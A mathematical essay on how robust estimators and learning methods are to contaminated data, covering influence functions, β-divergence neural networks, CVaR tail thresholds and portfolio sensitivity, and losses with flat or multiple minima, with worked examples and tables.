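*On robustness properties of convex risk minimization methods for pattern recognition*, by Christmann and Steinwart, gives conditions under which the influence function for classifiers of this type exists and is bounded. It covers kernel logistic regression, support vector machines, least squares and the loss used in AdaBoost as special cases. A mislabelled point affects these losses very differently. If the label is 1 and the classifier's score is −5, the slope of the loss with respect to the score has a magnitude of about 1 for logistic regression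 and support vector machines, 12 for least squares, and 148 for the exponential loss in AdaBoost.

Dumpert (2019), in *Quantitative Robustness of Localized Support Vector Machines*, restates a later result by Christmann, Van Messem and Steinwart. It requires a bounded, continuous kernel and a convex loss whose first and second derivatives with respect to the prediction are continuous and bounded. Let L be the steepest slope of the loss, and let κ be the largest value of √k(x, x). The influence function then satisfies

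‖IF(z)‖ ≤ 2κL/λ

and the prediction at any single input changes at a rate of at most κ times this. As Dumpert points out, one can check the conditions without knowing anything about the distribution P.

The strong convexity argument gives half this bound and holds at every contamination level. The penalty has curvature 2λ, so μ is 2λ. The gradient at each point is the sum of a loss term, of size at most κL, and a penalty term. At the optimum, the penalty term cancels the average loss term, so its size is also at most κL. Hence G is at most 2κL, and the fitted function moves by at most εκL/λ. The argument also covers support vector machines with the hinge loss, because it allows the loss to have a kink.

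With a Gaussian kernel and the logistic loss, κ and L are both 1. If λ is 0.1, contamination at level ε changes the score at any input by at most 10ε, so a tolerance of 0.1 gives a radius of at least 1%.

However, the guaranteed radius shrinks as the data set grows, because λ normally falls so that the classifier can learn finer patterns. The consistency theorem in Dumpert requires λ to approach zero slowly enough that λ²n grows without limit. If λ is n^(−1/4), for example, it is 0.1 for 10,000 records and 0.01 for 100 million, and the guaranteed radius falls from 1% to 0.1%. The true radius may not shrink as quickly, since this is only a lower bound.

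Dumpert extends the influence result to a method that divides the inputs into regions, fits a separate support vector machine in each, and combines their predictions. The overall influence function is still bounded, but the analysis applies the contamination level ε within each affected region. An adversary can concentrate on one region. If that region contains 10% of the clean data, an adversary who controls 1% of all records can account for about 9% of the records there. Contamination of 1% overall would therefore exceed a radius of 5% within that region.

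### Bounded influence in neural networks

Networks that predict numbers usually train on squared error, and one wrong response can then have unlimited influence. Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, replace squared error with a family of losses that give less weight to points far from the network's prediction. With normally distributed errors, a point that lies s standard deviations from the prediction contributes to the gradient in proportion to

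s·e^(−βs²/2)

Setting β to zero gives ordinary least squares, whose gradient grows without limit. For positive β, the contribution peaks at s = 1/√β and then falls towards zero. With β = 0.3, the peak is at 1.8 standard deviations, and a point 10 standard deviations away has almost no effect.

A larger β can increase sensitivity, because it also lowers the curvature. Under the formula in Ghosh and Jana, if the network's gradients stay fixed, the largest influence of a wrong response is proportional to (1 + β)^(3/2)/√β. This is smallest at β = 0.5, and is about 40% higher at β = 0.1 and 9% higher at β = 1.

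Ghosh and Jana prove that the influence of wrong responses on the network's parameters is bounded for every positive β. Bounding it across all inputs as well requires the gradients of the network's prediction with respect to its parameters to be bounded. If the curvature matrix has no inverse, as in many large networks, the parameters' influence function isn't unique, and the proof uses a generalised inverse.

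In one experiment, they trained networks with five hidden layers on 800 noisy samples of a curve that oscillates at a varying rate. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. They then replaced a share of the noise terms with values centred on 2 and measured the squared error on clean test data, averaged over 1,000 simulated data sets.

| Training loss | No contamination | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
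| Squared error | 0.0126 | 0.0702 | 0.2013 | 0.4102 |
| Absolute error | 0.0137 | 0.0148 | 0.0173 | 0.0256 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.0127 | 0.0132 | 0.1156 | 0.3148 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.0131 | 0.0133 | 0.0135 | 0.0140 |
| β = 1 | 0.0164 | 0.0162 | 0.0159 | 0.0159 |

With β = 0.1, 10% contamination has little effect, but 20% raises the error ninefold. A user could not predict this from the influence function, which is bounded and has a maximum only about a third higher than at β = 0.3. The paper also proves a breakdown point of 50% for every positive β, but this means only that the predictions stay finite. The proof assumes that training finds the minimum of the loss, while the convergence theorem guarantees only a stationary point. The method estimates the size of the noise while it fits the network, so overestimating the noise may bring bad points back into the range where they affect the fit.

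Wrong inputs can do more harm than wrong responses. In another simulation in the paper, the contamination replaced both, drawing the new inputs from a range ten times as wide. At 10% contamination, the test error with absolute loss rose from 0.0052 to 0.0646, slightly worse than the 0.0562 with squared loss. Absolute loss limits the effect of a wrong response, but the network's gradients can still grow with the inputs. With β = 0.1, the error rose only from 0.0042 to 0.0045 because the loss gave the bad records almost no weight.

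For classifiers, *rSDNet* (Jana and Ghosh, 2026) uses a related family of losses with two tuning parameters. Its influence function measures the effect of adding unusual inputs whose labels still follow the true class probabilities. If the network can represent those probabilities exactly, the influence is zero, because extra examples of a pattern it already fits perfectly don't change the optimum. Otherwise, the influence is bounded if the gradients of the network's output probabilities with respect to its parameters are bounded over all inputs. In the paper's examples, the gradient of the score before it becomes a probability is bounded when the hidden layer uses tanh, but grows with the input when it uses ReLU, which is more common.

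This result doesn't cover wrong labels. Jana and Ghosh bound the extra loss from label errors when each label has the same chance of being wrong and every wrong class is equally likely. Their bound isn't a robustness radius because it covers only this one, fairly mild direction of contamination. An adversary who relabels shirts as coats and changes nothing else could do more damage with the same number of errors.

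The experiments also used random label errors. The table compares the accuracy of ordinary cross-entropy and two settings of the new loss on correctly labelled test images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes.

| Training loss | Clean labels | 10% wrong | 30% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.9% | 80.2% | 69.6% | 62.0% |
| rSDNet (0.1, −0.5) | 89.5% | 88.7% | 81.8% | 62.1% |
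| rSDNet (0.05, −0.8) | 86.5% | 86.1% | 84.3% | 84.4% |

The first rSDNet setting does not reduce accuracy on clean labels and protects well against 10% label errors, but it is no better than cross-entropy when half the labels are wrong. The second lowers accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on clean labels and raises it by 22 points when half are wrong. A user therefore needs some idea of the contamination level before choosing a loss function.

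### What low sensitivity costs

The median's low sensitivity also makes it less precise. For normal data, its sampling variance is about 1.57/n, compared with 1/n for the mean, so it needs 57% more data to be equally precise. Huber's loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, is a compromise between the two. If the switch comes at 1.345 standard deviations, a common choice, the variance is about 1.05/n, which recovers most of the precision the median loses. Compared with the median, the gross-error sensitivity rises from 1.25 to 1.64, and the exact radius at a tolerance of 0.1 falls by about a fifth, from 7.4% to 5.8%.

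In the curve-fitting experiment, replacing squared error with β = 0.3 or β = 1 reduces accuracy on clean data more than it appears from the table, because noise in the test data adds 0.01 to every figure, however good the network is. On clean data, the fitted curve contributes an error of about 0.0026 for squared error, 0.0031 for β = 0.3 and 0.0064 for β = 1. So β = 0.3 raises this error by about a fifth, and β = 1 makes it roughly two and a half times as large.

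Because real test data may be contaminated too, Ghosh and Jana dropped the 20% of test cases with the largest errors before comparing methods. On a concrete-strength data set, the squared error on the remaining cases was 14.0 for least squares, 10.9 for β = 0.5 and 13.9 for β = 1. This comparison favours robust losses, because it also drops any genuine but unusual cases that they fit badly.

Low sensitivity can also make a network hard to train. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, Jana and Ghosh report 67.8% accuracy for cross-entropy on clean labels but 10% for mean absolute error, which is no better than guessing. One rSDNet setting reached 19%. A likely reason is that these losses give little weight to examples when the network assigns a low probability to the correct class, as it does for nearly every example at the start of training.

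Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026), in *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*, ask how accurate an estimator can be if its output must not depend too much on any single record. They define worst-case stability as the largest change in the estimate that replacing one record can cause in any data set of size n. If this change is at most s, replacing k records moves the estimate by at most ks. A deterministic estimator therefore stays within tolerance r when someone replaces any fraction of the records up to r/(ns).

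For the mean of values between −10 and 10, s is 20/n, so this share is 0.5% at a tolerance of 0.1. Halving the estimate would double the share to 1%, but if the true mean is 5, the estimate would then be about 2.5. That error is far larger than the sampling error of 0.03 for 10,000 records with a standard deviation of 3. In the extreme case, an estimator that always returns zero has the largest possible radius but does not use the data.

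Chakraborty and colleagues call a trade-off sharp if there is a critical level of stability. An estimator can meet any stability requirement weaker than this level while losing at most a constant factor in accuracy. Under a much stricter requirement, no estimator can do better than one that ignores the data. In a gradual trade-off, accuracy falls steadily as the requirement tightens.

Average-case stability is a weaker requirement that limits the typical effect of a record rather than the largest. For bounded data, estimating the mean to a given accuracy takes roughly the same level of stability under both requirements, but for heavy-tailed data the levels differ substantially. Average-case stability gives little protection against an adversary because, in a data set of 10,000 records, it allows one record to have thousands of times the average effect.

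## What happens when the decision depends on a tail threshold?

Some decisions should depend more on bad outcomes than on typical ones. A hospital may want a triage policy that works for the 5% of patients it serves worst, and a pension fund may care mainly about its worst months. The usual objective in such cases is CVaR, the average loss over the worst share α. The tail threshold θ is the loss level that separates this worst share from the rest. In finance, θ is called value-at-risk (VaR), and CVaR is often called expected shortfall.

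Bad data can affect a CVaR decision by changing the losses in the tail or by changing which records belong to the tail. Mulumudi and colleagues argue that the second effect makes these decisions fragile, and claim that the robustness radius collapses when few losses lie near the threshold. That claim is true for portfolios and other problems with linear losses, but false for many other problems.

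### Solving for the decision and the threshold together

Minimising CVaR directly is awkward because the tail changes whenever the decision does. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a way round this by treating the threshold as a second unknown. For each decision h, CVaR is the smallest value, over all θ, of

θ + (1/α) · E_P[(ℓ(h, Z) − θ)₊]

where (x)₊ equals x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a decision produces ten equally likely losses, 1 to 10, and α is 20%. The worst two losses average 9.5. With θ = 8, the formula gives 8 + 5 × (1 + 2)/10 = 9.5, and with θ = 5 it gives 12.5.

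Raising θ slightly increases the first term by the same amount and decreases the second by P(ℓ > θ)/α times that amount. The two changes balance when exactly a share α of losses exceeds θ, which is why the minimum falls at the threshold. In the example, this holds for every θ between 8 and 9, because no loss lies in between.

We can now choose h and θ together by minimising one ordinary average. If the losses are convex in h, the joint problem is convex too, and for portfolios it becomes a linear programme, as *Robust Optimization Approaches for Portfolio Selection* (2020) describes. At a smooth optimum, two equations hold:

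P(ℓ(h, Z) > θ) = α

E_P[g(h, Z); ℓ(h, Z) > θ] = 0

Here g is the gradient of the loss, as before, and the notation after the semicolon means records below the threshold count as zero. The first equation fixes the size of the tail, and the second requires the gradients within it to cancel.

### The quantile margin

Mulumudi and colleagues measure how many losses lie near the threshold θ with what they call the quantile margin. It is the probability that a loss falls within u of θ, divided by u, in the limit as u goes to zero. If the losses have density f at the threshold, the margin is 2f.

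Their Theorem 4.8 applies the influence-function formula to the two equations together, replacing H with J, the joint curvature matrix for h and θ. The entry of J for the threshold alone is f/α. As f approaches zero, J becomes nearly singular and ‖J⁻¹‖ grows without limit.

The paper's lower bound from the previous section, Corollary 4.10, has ‖J⁻¹‖ in the denominator, so it shrinks to zero. A lower bound can go to zero while the radius stays the same, so this does not establish the paper's conclusion that "the local robustness radius collapses at quantile criticality". Whether the radius also goes to zero depends on how much the decision changes when the threshold moves.

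### Eliminating the threshold

The paper gives no proof of Theorem 4.8, but we can derive the influence function directly and separate the two movements. Let τ(z) be 1 if the bad point z has a loss above the threshold and 0 if not. Let m and V be the mean and covariance matrix of the gradients among records exactly at the threshold.

Contamination at z changes the share of records in the tail at a rate of τ(z) − α. Raising the threshold removes records at a rate of f for each unit. Moving the decision changes the losses near the threshold, and this brings records in at a rate of f·m for each unit of movement. The share must remain α, so these effects cancel, which gives

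IF_θ(z) = m·IF_h(z) + (τ(z) − α)/f

The last term causes the instability. When f is small, the threshold has to move far to remove or add enough records.

The gradients in the tail must also continue to cancel. Substituting the expression for IF_θ into that condition eliminates the threshold and leaves

IF_h(z) = −(A + fV)⁻¹ [τ(z)(g(z) − m) + αm]

where A = E_P[∇²ℓ; ℓ > θ] is the curvature of the losses in the tail, again counting other records as zero.

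This calculation uses only the paper's own equations, and it changes the conclusion. The density f now appears in the divisor together with A, rather than alone. Suppose A is positive definite, meaning that the losses in the tail curve upwards in every direction. Then, if the gradients are bounded, the influence on the decision stays bounded as f goes to zero, even though the threshold becomes unstable.

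A bad record below the threshold also has some influence, through the term αm, because it takes up part of the data set and so the worst share α reaches slightly further down into the clean records. This influence is usually much smaller than that of a bad record in the tail. Since A is α times the average curvature in the tail, a record above the threshold has an influence of order 1/α, while one below it has an influence of order 1.

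The formula doesn't apply to bad points exactly at the threshold, because a tiny change in h or θ moves them in or out of the tail. For points just above the threshold, the formula holds only until the threshold rises to reach them. After that, only part of the bad data counts as tail data.

### When the decision stays put

Suppose a warehouse chooses a stock level h, measured from its usual level. Each day's loss is a fixed cost, which the stock level can't change, plus (h − x)². Demand x is −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the fixed cost. The fixed cost is zero on 89% of days and 120 on 9% of days. On the remaining 2%, it is spread evenly between 10 and 110. The warehouse chooses h to minimise its average loss over the worst 10% of days.

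The best stock level is zero. The threshold falls in the middle of the sparse range between 10 and 110, where the density f is only 0.0002. If bad records can have any fixed cost and any demand between −1 and 1, the worst ones have a high fixed cost and a demand of 1. At 0.5% contamination, they raise the threshold by about 23 but move the stock level by only 0.05.

Stretching the sparse range to ten times its width makes f ten times smaller. The table gives the results for both versions, with a tolerance of 0.05 on the stock level.

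| | Sparse range 100 wide | Sparse range 1,000 wide |
|---|---|---|
| Density f at the threshold | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |
| Threshold shift at 0.5% contamination | 23 | 226 |
| Decision shift at 0.5% contamination | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Exact radius | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Bound from Corollary 4.10, with C = 1 | 0.0005% | 0.00005% |
| Bound from strong convexity | 0.25% | 0.25% |

The bound from Corollary 4.10 is about a thousand times too small in the first version and ten thousand times too small in the second. In general, ‖J⁻¹‖ is at least α/f, and the largest change that a bad point makes to the two equations is at least (1 − α)/α. The bound therefore can't exceed rf/(C(1 − α)), so it goes to zero as f does, even if the decision hardly moves.

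The bound also depends on the unit used to record losses. If the first warehouse records its losses in hundreds of dollars instead of dollars, the bound rises from 0.0005% to 0.011%, because J combines the curvature of the decision with that of a threshold measured in money. The stock level and its true radius do not change.

The last row of the table adapts the strong convexity argument from the previous section to CVaR, with μ and G as defined there. If every record's loss has curvature at least μ, so does CVaR. Contamination puts at most a share ε of bad records into the tail, and they push out an equal share of clean ones. Each change alters the total gradient in the tail by at most εG. Dividing by the size of the tail gives, for ε up to α,

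‖h_ε − h*‖ ≤ 2εG/(αμ)

The radius is therefore at least αμr/(2G), as long as this is no more than α. This bound doesn't depend on the density of losses at the threshold, so it is no weaker when few losses fall near it.

A small α in the bound makes the decision less robust, however. If the warehouse minimised its average loss over all days, contamination at level ε would move the stock level by at most ε, and the radius would be 5%. Focusing on the worst 10% of days cuts the radius to 0.5%, because an adversary can put every bad record in the tail. At α = 1%, the same kind of contamination could do about a hundred times as much damage as it does to the average.

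### When the radius does collapse

In portfolio choice, the loss is linear in the decision. If a fund puts a share h of its money in one asset and 1 − h in another, its loss is hX + (1 − h)Y, where X and Y are the losses on the two assets. A linear function has no curvature, so A is zero and the influence on the decision becomes

IF_h(z) = −(fV)⁻¹ [τ(z)(g(z) − m) + αm]

Here the whole influence is divided by f, so it grows without limit as f goes to zero. The objective's only curvature comes from records that enter or leave the tail as the portfolio changes. If hardly any records are near the threshold, changing the portfolio weights leaves the tail nearly the same, the objective is almost flat, and a little contamination moves its minimum a long way. Mulumudi and colleagues are right about the collapse for these problems.

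The threshold's own influence is less predictable for linear losses. Theorem 4.8 includes a lower bound on it that is inversely proportional to the quantile margin. But when A is zero, both terms in IF_θ are of order 1/f, and they cancel exactly for some bad points z, so the lower bound can't hold for every z.

Even an ordinary distribution has a low density at the threshold if the threshold is far enough out in the tail. Suppose daily losses on two assets are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of one percentage point. By symmetry, the best weight on X is 50% for any α. The density f of the portfolio's losses at the threshold is 0.146 if α is 5% but 0.038 if α is 1%. With m = 0 and V = 2, a bad record above the threshold has an influence of (Y − X)/(2f) on the weight, so the weight is almost four times as sensitive to such a record when α is 1%.

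The next table gives the weight on X after 0.1% contamination, about one false record in four years of trading days. In the false record, X loses 10 or 30 points and Y loses nothing. The weights are exact solutions, without the linear approximation.

| Objective | Clean data | False loss of 10 points | False loss of 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 50% | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 50% | 46.5% | 39.3% |
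| CVaR, worst 1% | 50% | 34.8% | 7.3% |

At α = 1%, a single false record can shift nearly all the money out of one of two identical assets. At α = 5%, the portfolio is far more stable, and the larger error moves it less than it moves the minimum-variance portfolio. This is because a bad record's influence on CVaR grows in proportion to the size of the loss, while its influence on the variance grows with the square of the loss. CVaR is therefore not always the more fragile choice, and its fragility depends mainly on how far into the tail α is set.

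### Can the threshold jump?

Mulumudi and colleagues also make a claim about the threshold alone, for a fixed decision. Their Theorem 4.5 uses the Lévy-Prokhorov distance to measure changes in the distribution of losses. Two distributions are within δ of each other if we can turn one into the other by changing a share δ of the probability arbitrarily and moving the rest by at most δ. The theorem assumes that the threshold is unique. If the quantile margin is at least some positive m₀, a small change of size δ moves the threshold by at most Cδ/m₀, but if the margin is zero, arbitrarily small changes can make the threshold jump by a fixed amount.

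If the threshold θ is unique, arbitrarily small contamination can't move it by a fixed amount. For any distance c > 0, the share of losses at or above θ + c is strictly less than α. To raise the threshold past θ + c, an adversary must make up the difference, which is impossible if δ is small enough. The same argument applies below θ. Such a jump would require an interval with no losses, but then every value in that interval would be a valid threshold, so θ wouldn't be unique.

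The ten losses from 1 to 10 have such a gap. With α = 20%, any θ from 8 to 9 is a minimiser. A tiny amount of contamination leaves only one minimiser, which is 9 if the contaminating losses are large and 8 if they are small.

If the threshold θ is unique but has zero margin, contamination moves it quickly but continuously. Suppose a share u² of losses lies within a distance u of θ on each side. The margin is then the limit of 2u²/u as u approaches zero, which is zero. With α = 10%, contamination at level ε by very large losses raises the threshold by about √(0.9ε), which is 0.0095 for one bad record in 10,000 and still 0.00095 for one in a million. The rate of change at ε = 0 is infinite, so a first-order bound is useless.

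A proof in the paper's appendix supports this calculation. If the probability within distance u of the threshold grows like u^κ on each side, an error of size ε in the estimated tail shares moves the threshold by at most order ε^(1/κ), which is √ε when κ = 2.

The first half of the theorem has a different problem, because the quantile margin adds up the losses on both sides of the threshold. Suppose the density is 1 just below θ, but only a share u² of the losses lies within a distance u above it. The margin is 1, but contamination by large losses pushes the threshold up into the sparse side, again by about √(0.9ε). A linear bound needs enough losses on each side separately. The assumption in the appendix includes this requirement, but the definition of the margin doesn't.

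CVaR is fairly insensitive to small errors in the threshold, even when the threshold is hard to locate. The threshold minimises the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula, which is therefore flat in θ at that point. Mulumudi and colleagues prove that, with enough losses on both sides, misplacing the threshold adds an error of order e^((κ+1)/κ) to the estimated CVaR, where e is the largest error in the estimated tail shares. The exponent is above 1 for every κ, so the added error shrinks faster than e. With κ = 2 and e = 1%, it is of order 0.1%.

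### One record that flips the choice

The last part of their case for fragility concerns a choice between two options. Proposition 4.11 states that, for some heavy-tailed losses, a single observation can flip the CVaR choice with probability at least of order

n^(1−p)/(log n)²

even though one option is clearly better in the population. Here n is the number of records, and p, between 1 and 2, describes the tail. The losses have a finite mean but an infinite variance.

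In the construction, slightly more than a share 1 − α of records equal zero. The rest are positive and exceed a large value y with probability 1/(y^p (log y)²). Option A's loss is the record's value z. Option B's loss is zero when z is zero and z + γ otherwise, so B is slightly worse on every positive record except those between n and 2n, where its loss is lower by Cn. These records are so rare that A has the lower CVaR in the population once n is large.

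With n = 10,000, α = 10%, γ = 1, C = 0.5 and 9% of records positive, a typical sample has about 900 positive records, so B's total loss is about 900 higher than A's. But if one record equals 15,000, B's loss on that record is 5,000 lower than A's, which gives B the lower total by a wide margin. Replacing that record with a zero gives A the lower total again. With p = 1.5, the chance that a sample contains exactly one record between 10,000 and 20,000, and none above 20,000, is about seven in a million.

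In Mulumudi and colleagues' construction, ordinary mean minimisation flips on the same samples as CVaR, so the construction doesn't support their claim that this behaviour distinguishes the two. At least a share 1 − α of the losses are zero, so all the positive losses fit in the tail and CVaR equals the mean divided by α. The proof relies on this identity. Dividing both options' scores by the same number never changes which option wins.

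The losses in the construction also change with n, because the range where B does better moves outwards as the sample grows. Real options don't behave this way, but the effect doesn't depend on the losses changing. If A and B have independent heavy-tailed losses that don't change with n, a single record larger than n times the gap between their means can reverse the comparison of averages, and such records occur with a probability of the same order.

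CVaR makes this kind of flip easier than the mean does when the tail threshold is fixed in advance and the gap between the two options is the same under both measures. One record of size ℓ changes the mean by ℓ/n but CVaR by about ℓ/(αn). With α = 5%, a record one-twentieth the size can therefore flip the decision. If p = 1.5, records of at least that smaller size are about ninety times as common, ignoring logarithms.

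The proposition is too weak for contamination because it covers only samples that contain a decisive record by chance, and an adversary can supply one. In the example, replacing any one record in a typical sample with the value 15,000 flips the choice from A to B. The probability that some single replacement changes the result is therefore close to 1 for large n, far above the stated lower bound.

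### Reporting a risk and choosing a position

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) had already questioned CVaR's robustness in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*. They found a conflict between robustness and subadditivity, the requirement that the combined risk of two positions never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. CVaR is subadditive, unlike VaR, but estimates of CVaR from past losses are less robust than estimates of VaR. They also found that a risk measure's sensitivity can vary greatly with the estimation method.

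Influence functions explain the ranking. For a fixed position, a loss of size z influences VaR at the rate

(τ(z) − α)/f

which, as with the median, depends only on the side where z falls. The influence on CVaR is

θ + (z − θ)₊/α − CVaR

which keeps growing with z. For standard normal losses and α = 5%, VaR is 1.64 and CVaR is 2.06. Contamination of 0.1% by losses of 10 raises VaR by 0.009 and CVaR by 0.17. If the bad losses are 100, VaR rises by the same 0.009 and CVaR by 1.97, nearly doubling. *Making heads or tails of systemic risk measures* (2022) reports the same pattern for CoVaR and CoES, versions of the two measures that describe one party's losses when another is in distress.

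VaR is very sensitive when the density f is small near the threshold, so someone who reports VaR should check how many losses lie there. The influence on CVaR doesn't depend on f, and the main concern is how large a false loss could be.

An insurer wants its risk figure to rise when a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin appears, even though the distribution of losses has barely changed by the usual measures of distance. For this reason, Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012) argue in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures* that Hampel's classical notion of robustness, which requires nearby distributions to give nearby estimates, doesn't suit risk measurement. They replace its yes-or-no test with an index that captures the trade-off between robustness and sensitivity to the tail.

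The ranking can also change when a risk measure is optimised instead of just reported. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (2018) finds that, in many simple problems, optimising VaR generally leads to non-robust solutions, while optimising expected shortfall leads to robust ones. The paper presents this as a strong argument against using VaR in banking and insurance regulation.

Suppose a trader can earn a small premium by selling a contract that costs her 1,000 with a probability of 4.9% and nothing otherwise. With α = 5%, and ignoring the premium, the contract's VaR is zero, so a trader who minimises VaR will sell it. If the true probability is 5.1%, the VaR is 1,000. The contract's CVaR is 980 at the lower probability and 1,000 at the higher one, so a trader who minimises CVaR takes the large loss into account in both cases. Minimising VaR encourages people to put large losses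 just beyond the threshold, where correcting a tiny error in the probabilities can sharply increase VaR.

So Cont and colleagues' ranking doesn't hold for decisions. The opposite ranking doesn't give a robustness radius either, because it doesn't limit how far contamination can move the optimal weights. In the two-asset portfolio, contamination can move these weights a great deal under CVaR at α = 1%.

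### Trimming and capping the tail

One remedy is to leave out the most extreme losses. Interval CVaR can do this because it averages only the losses between two quantiles, such as the worst 10% of cases excluding the worst 1%. *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the fitted regression is robust in Hampel's sense if and only if the upper quantile level is below 100%, so trimming any positive fraction of the largest losses is enough.

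The result concerns arbitrarily small contamination and doesn't give a percentage of bad records that the rule can tolerate. If the rule trims 1% of cases and 2% of the records are bad, half of the bad records can remain in the average. Trimming also discards real catastrophes along with false ones, which may defeat the purpose of using CVaR.

Whether a method is robust also depends on which distributions count as close. The same paper contrasts its result with earlier work on kernel methods, where ordinary empirical risk minimisation does pass a robustness test of this kind. That work uses a stricter notion of closeness, which also compares the tails through the average of a function that can grow with the magnitude of the data. Under this restriction, an adversary can't add a few enormous values, because they would change that average too much.

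Mulumudi and colleagues propose capping each record's contribution instead of trimming. Their method randomly splits the data into blocks and, for every pair (h, θ), computes the capped Rockafellar-Uryasev objective in each block and takes the median. It picks the pair with the smallest median. The adversary must choose the bad records without knowing the split.

If the losses have a finite mean square M, contamination at level ε adds an error of order √(Mε)/α to the estimated CVaR of every decision. With M = 1, α = 5% and ε = 0.1%, the error is about 0.6, ignoring constant factors. That could be as large as the differences between the options. Lowering ε to 0.001% reduces the error to about 0.06.

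The decision can shift even when CVaR is estimated accurately. If the estimate is off by at most e for every h, the chosen decision's true CVaR is at most 2e above the minimum. When CVaR has curvature at least μ, the decision therefore shifts by at most 2√(e/μ). Since e is of order √ε, this bound shrinks only with the fourth root of ε, so reducing the contamination by a factor of 10,000 reduces the bound by a factor of ten. For linear losses there is no such μ, so the bound doesn't apply.

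The paper's algorithm is also feasible only in low dimensions, as Mulumudi and colleagues acknowledge, because it tries every point on a grid of decisions and thresholds, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of parameters. It would be feasible for the warehouse and the two-asset fund, but not for a neural network.

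## Why does the guarantee fail when the loss has flat or multiple minima?

The first-order radius assumes that the average loss curves upwards at h* and that refitting on contaminated data returns the minimum nearest to h*. Neural networks usually break both assumptions, and the loss of a CVaR portfolio has almost no curvature when few losses lie near its threshold. If there is no curvature, the radius is zero, which is valid but certifies no tolerance to contamination. The radius can also be far too large when the loss has several minima, because refitting may return a different one.

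### Flat minima

Suppose the average clean loss is h⁴/4, so h* is 0, and bad records can have any loss whose gradient is at most 1 in size. The worst bad records push steadily in one direction, for example with the loss −h. The stationarity equation is then (1 − ε)h³ = ε, so the decision moves to

h_ε = (ε/(1 − ε))^(1/3)

This shift reaches a tolerance of 0.1 when ε/(1 − ε) is 0.001, so the radius is just under 0.1%. If the clean loss were h²/2, the same records would move the decision by ε/(1 − ε), and the radius would be 9.1%.

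The curvature of h⁴/4 is 3h², which is zero at h*. The influence function is therefore infinite, and the first-order radius is zero for every tolerance. The true radius is small but positive. One bad record in a million moves the decision by 0.01, and one in a billion still moves it by 0.001.

A little curvature at h* makes the first-order radius positive but still too low. If the clean loss is 0.0005h² + h⁴/4, the curvature at h* is 0.001 and the first-order radius at a tolerance of 0.1 is 0.01%. The exact radius is 0.11%, because the curvature increases as the decision moves away from h*.

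A loss can also be flat along a whole line. This happens when a regression predicts ax₁ + bx₂ with the loss ½(ax₁ + bx₂ − y)² and every clean record has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and y = 0, because every pair (a, b) with a + b = 0 then fits perfectly. Training that starts at (0, 0) stays there, so we can take (0, 0) as h*. If we add bad records with x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 and y = 1, the only pair that fits both kinds of record is a = ½, b = −½. This pair is the minimum for every positive ε, so the decision moves by about 0.71 however few bad records there are.

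The radius for any tolerance below 0.71 is therefore zero. Yet the predictions for the clean inputs don't change, while the prediction for the input (1, −1) goes from 0 to 1. These records do no harm to a user who sets a tolerance only on predictions for inputs like the clean ones, but a user who also cares about unusual inputs has no protection.

Large networks resemble this regression. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, point out that networks with more parameters than training records have many global optima, and that the details of the optimisation strongly affect which one is reached in training.

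### Two minima

Suppose instead that the average clean loss is

(h² − 1)²/4 − 0.01h

The loss has one minimum near 1 and another near −1, with a hill between them. The term −0.01h makes the right-hand minimum slightly lower than the left-hand one, so h* is 1.005. Bad records have a loss of either h, which pushes the decision to the left, or −h, which pushes it to the right.

The curvature at h* is 2.03, so γ* is 0.493 and the first-order radius at a tolerance of 0.1 is 20.3%. We can also follow the right-hand minimum exactly. Under contamination by records with loss h, it satisfies

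(1 − ε)(h³ − h − 0.01) + ε = 0

The decision reaches 0.905, the edge of the tolerance, at ε = 14.8%. The first-order radius is too high because the curvature falls to 1.46 as the decision moves to that edge, so the same amount of contamination moves it further.

The global minimiser changes at a much lower contamination level. The bad records cancel the term −0.01h when ε/(1 − ε) = 0.01, or ε ≈ 0.99%. Above that level, the left-hand minimum is lower, and the best decision jumps from 1 to −1.

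This jump is a choice between two options, like the hospital's decision whether to adopt a treatment. If the best minimum beats its rival by Δ on the clean data, and a bad record's losses at the two minima differ by at most D, the choice can flip only once ε reaches about

Δ/(Δ + D)

Here Δ is 0.02 and D is 2, which gives 0.02/2.02, or 0.99%. The curvature at h* doesn't appear in this formula, so nothing computed from the loss around h* can reveal the jump.

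Gradient descent may not find the global minimiser, however. With small steps, it goes downhill from its starting point to the minimum on the same side of the peak between the minima. Contamination moves that peak. A run that starts at 0.05 ends near 1 on clean data, but once contamination passes 5.6%, the peak has moved past 0.05 and the run ends at the left minimum.

| How the decision is found | Radius at tolerance 0.1 |
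|---|---|
| First-order estimate | 20.3% |
| Gradient descent from h* | 14.8% |
| Gradient descent from 0.05 | 5.6% |
| Global minimiser | 0.99% |
| Gradient descent from −0.005 | 0.50% |

The local radius that Mulumudi and colleagues define follows the solution near h*, so it corresponds to 14.8%. That figure applies to a team that has trained on clean data and continues from h* after some bad records arrive. Most teams train once, from a random start, on data that are already contaminated. Their training may end at a solution away from h*, which the local radius doesn't cover.

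Whether the jump matters depends on the tolerance. Moving from h* to −1 raises the clean loss by only 0.02, and moving to 0.905 raises it by 0.009. A user who tolerates an extra loss of 0.03 would accept either move. The jump would also be harmless if h were a weight in a network whose predictions depend only on h².

Real networks have many such mirror images. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the parameters but not the predictions. Ghosh and Jana allow for this by assuming that a network's predictions determine its parameters only up to these symmetries. For networks trained from random starts, a tolerance on predictions therefore makes more sense than one on parameters. Such a tolerance still doesn't rule out a jump to a minimum that makes different predictions.

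### A minimum that disappears

As contamination by records with loss h increases, the right-hand minimum and the hilltop move towards each other. They meet at h = 0.577, when ε is 28.3%, and the minimum disappears. Gradient descent from h* then ends at h = −1.15.

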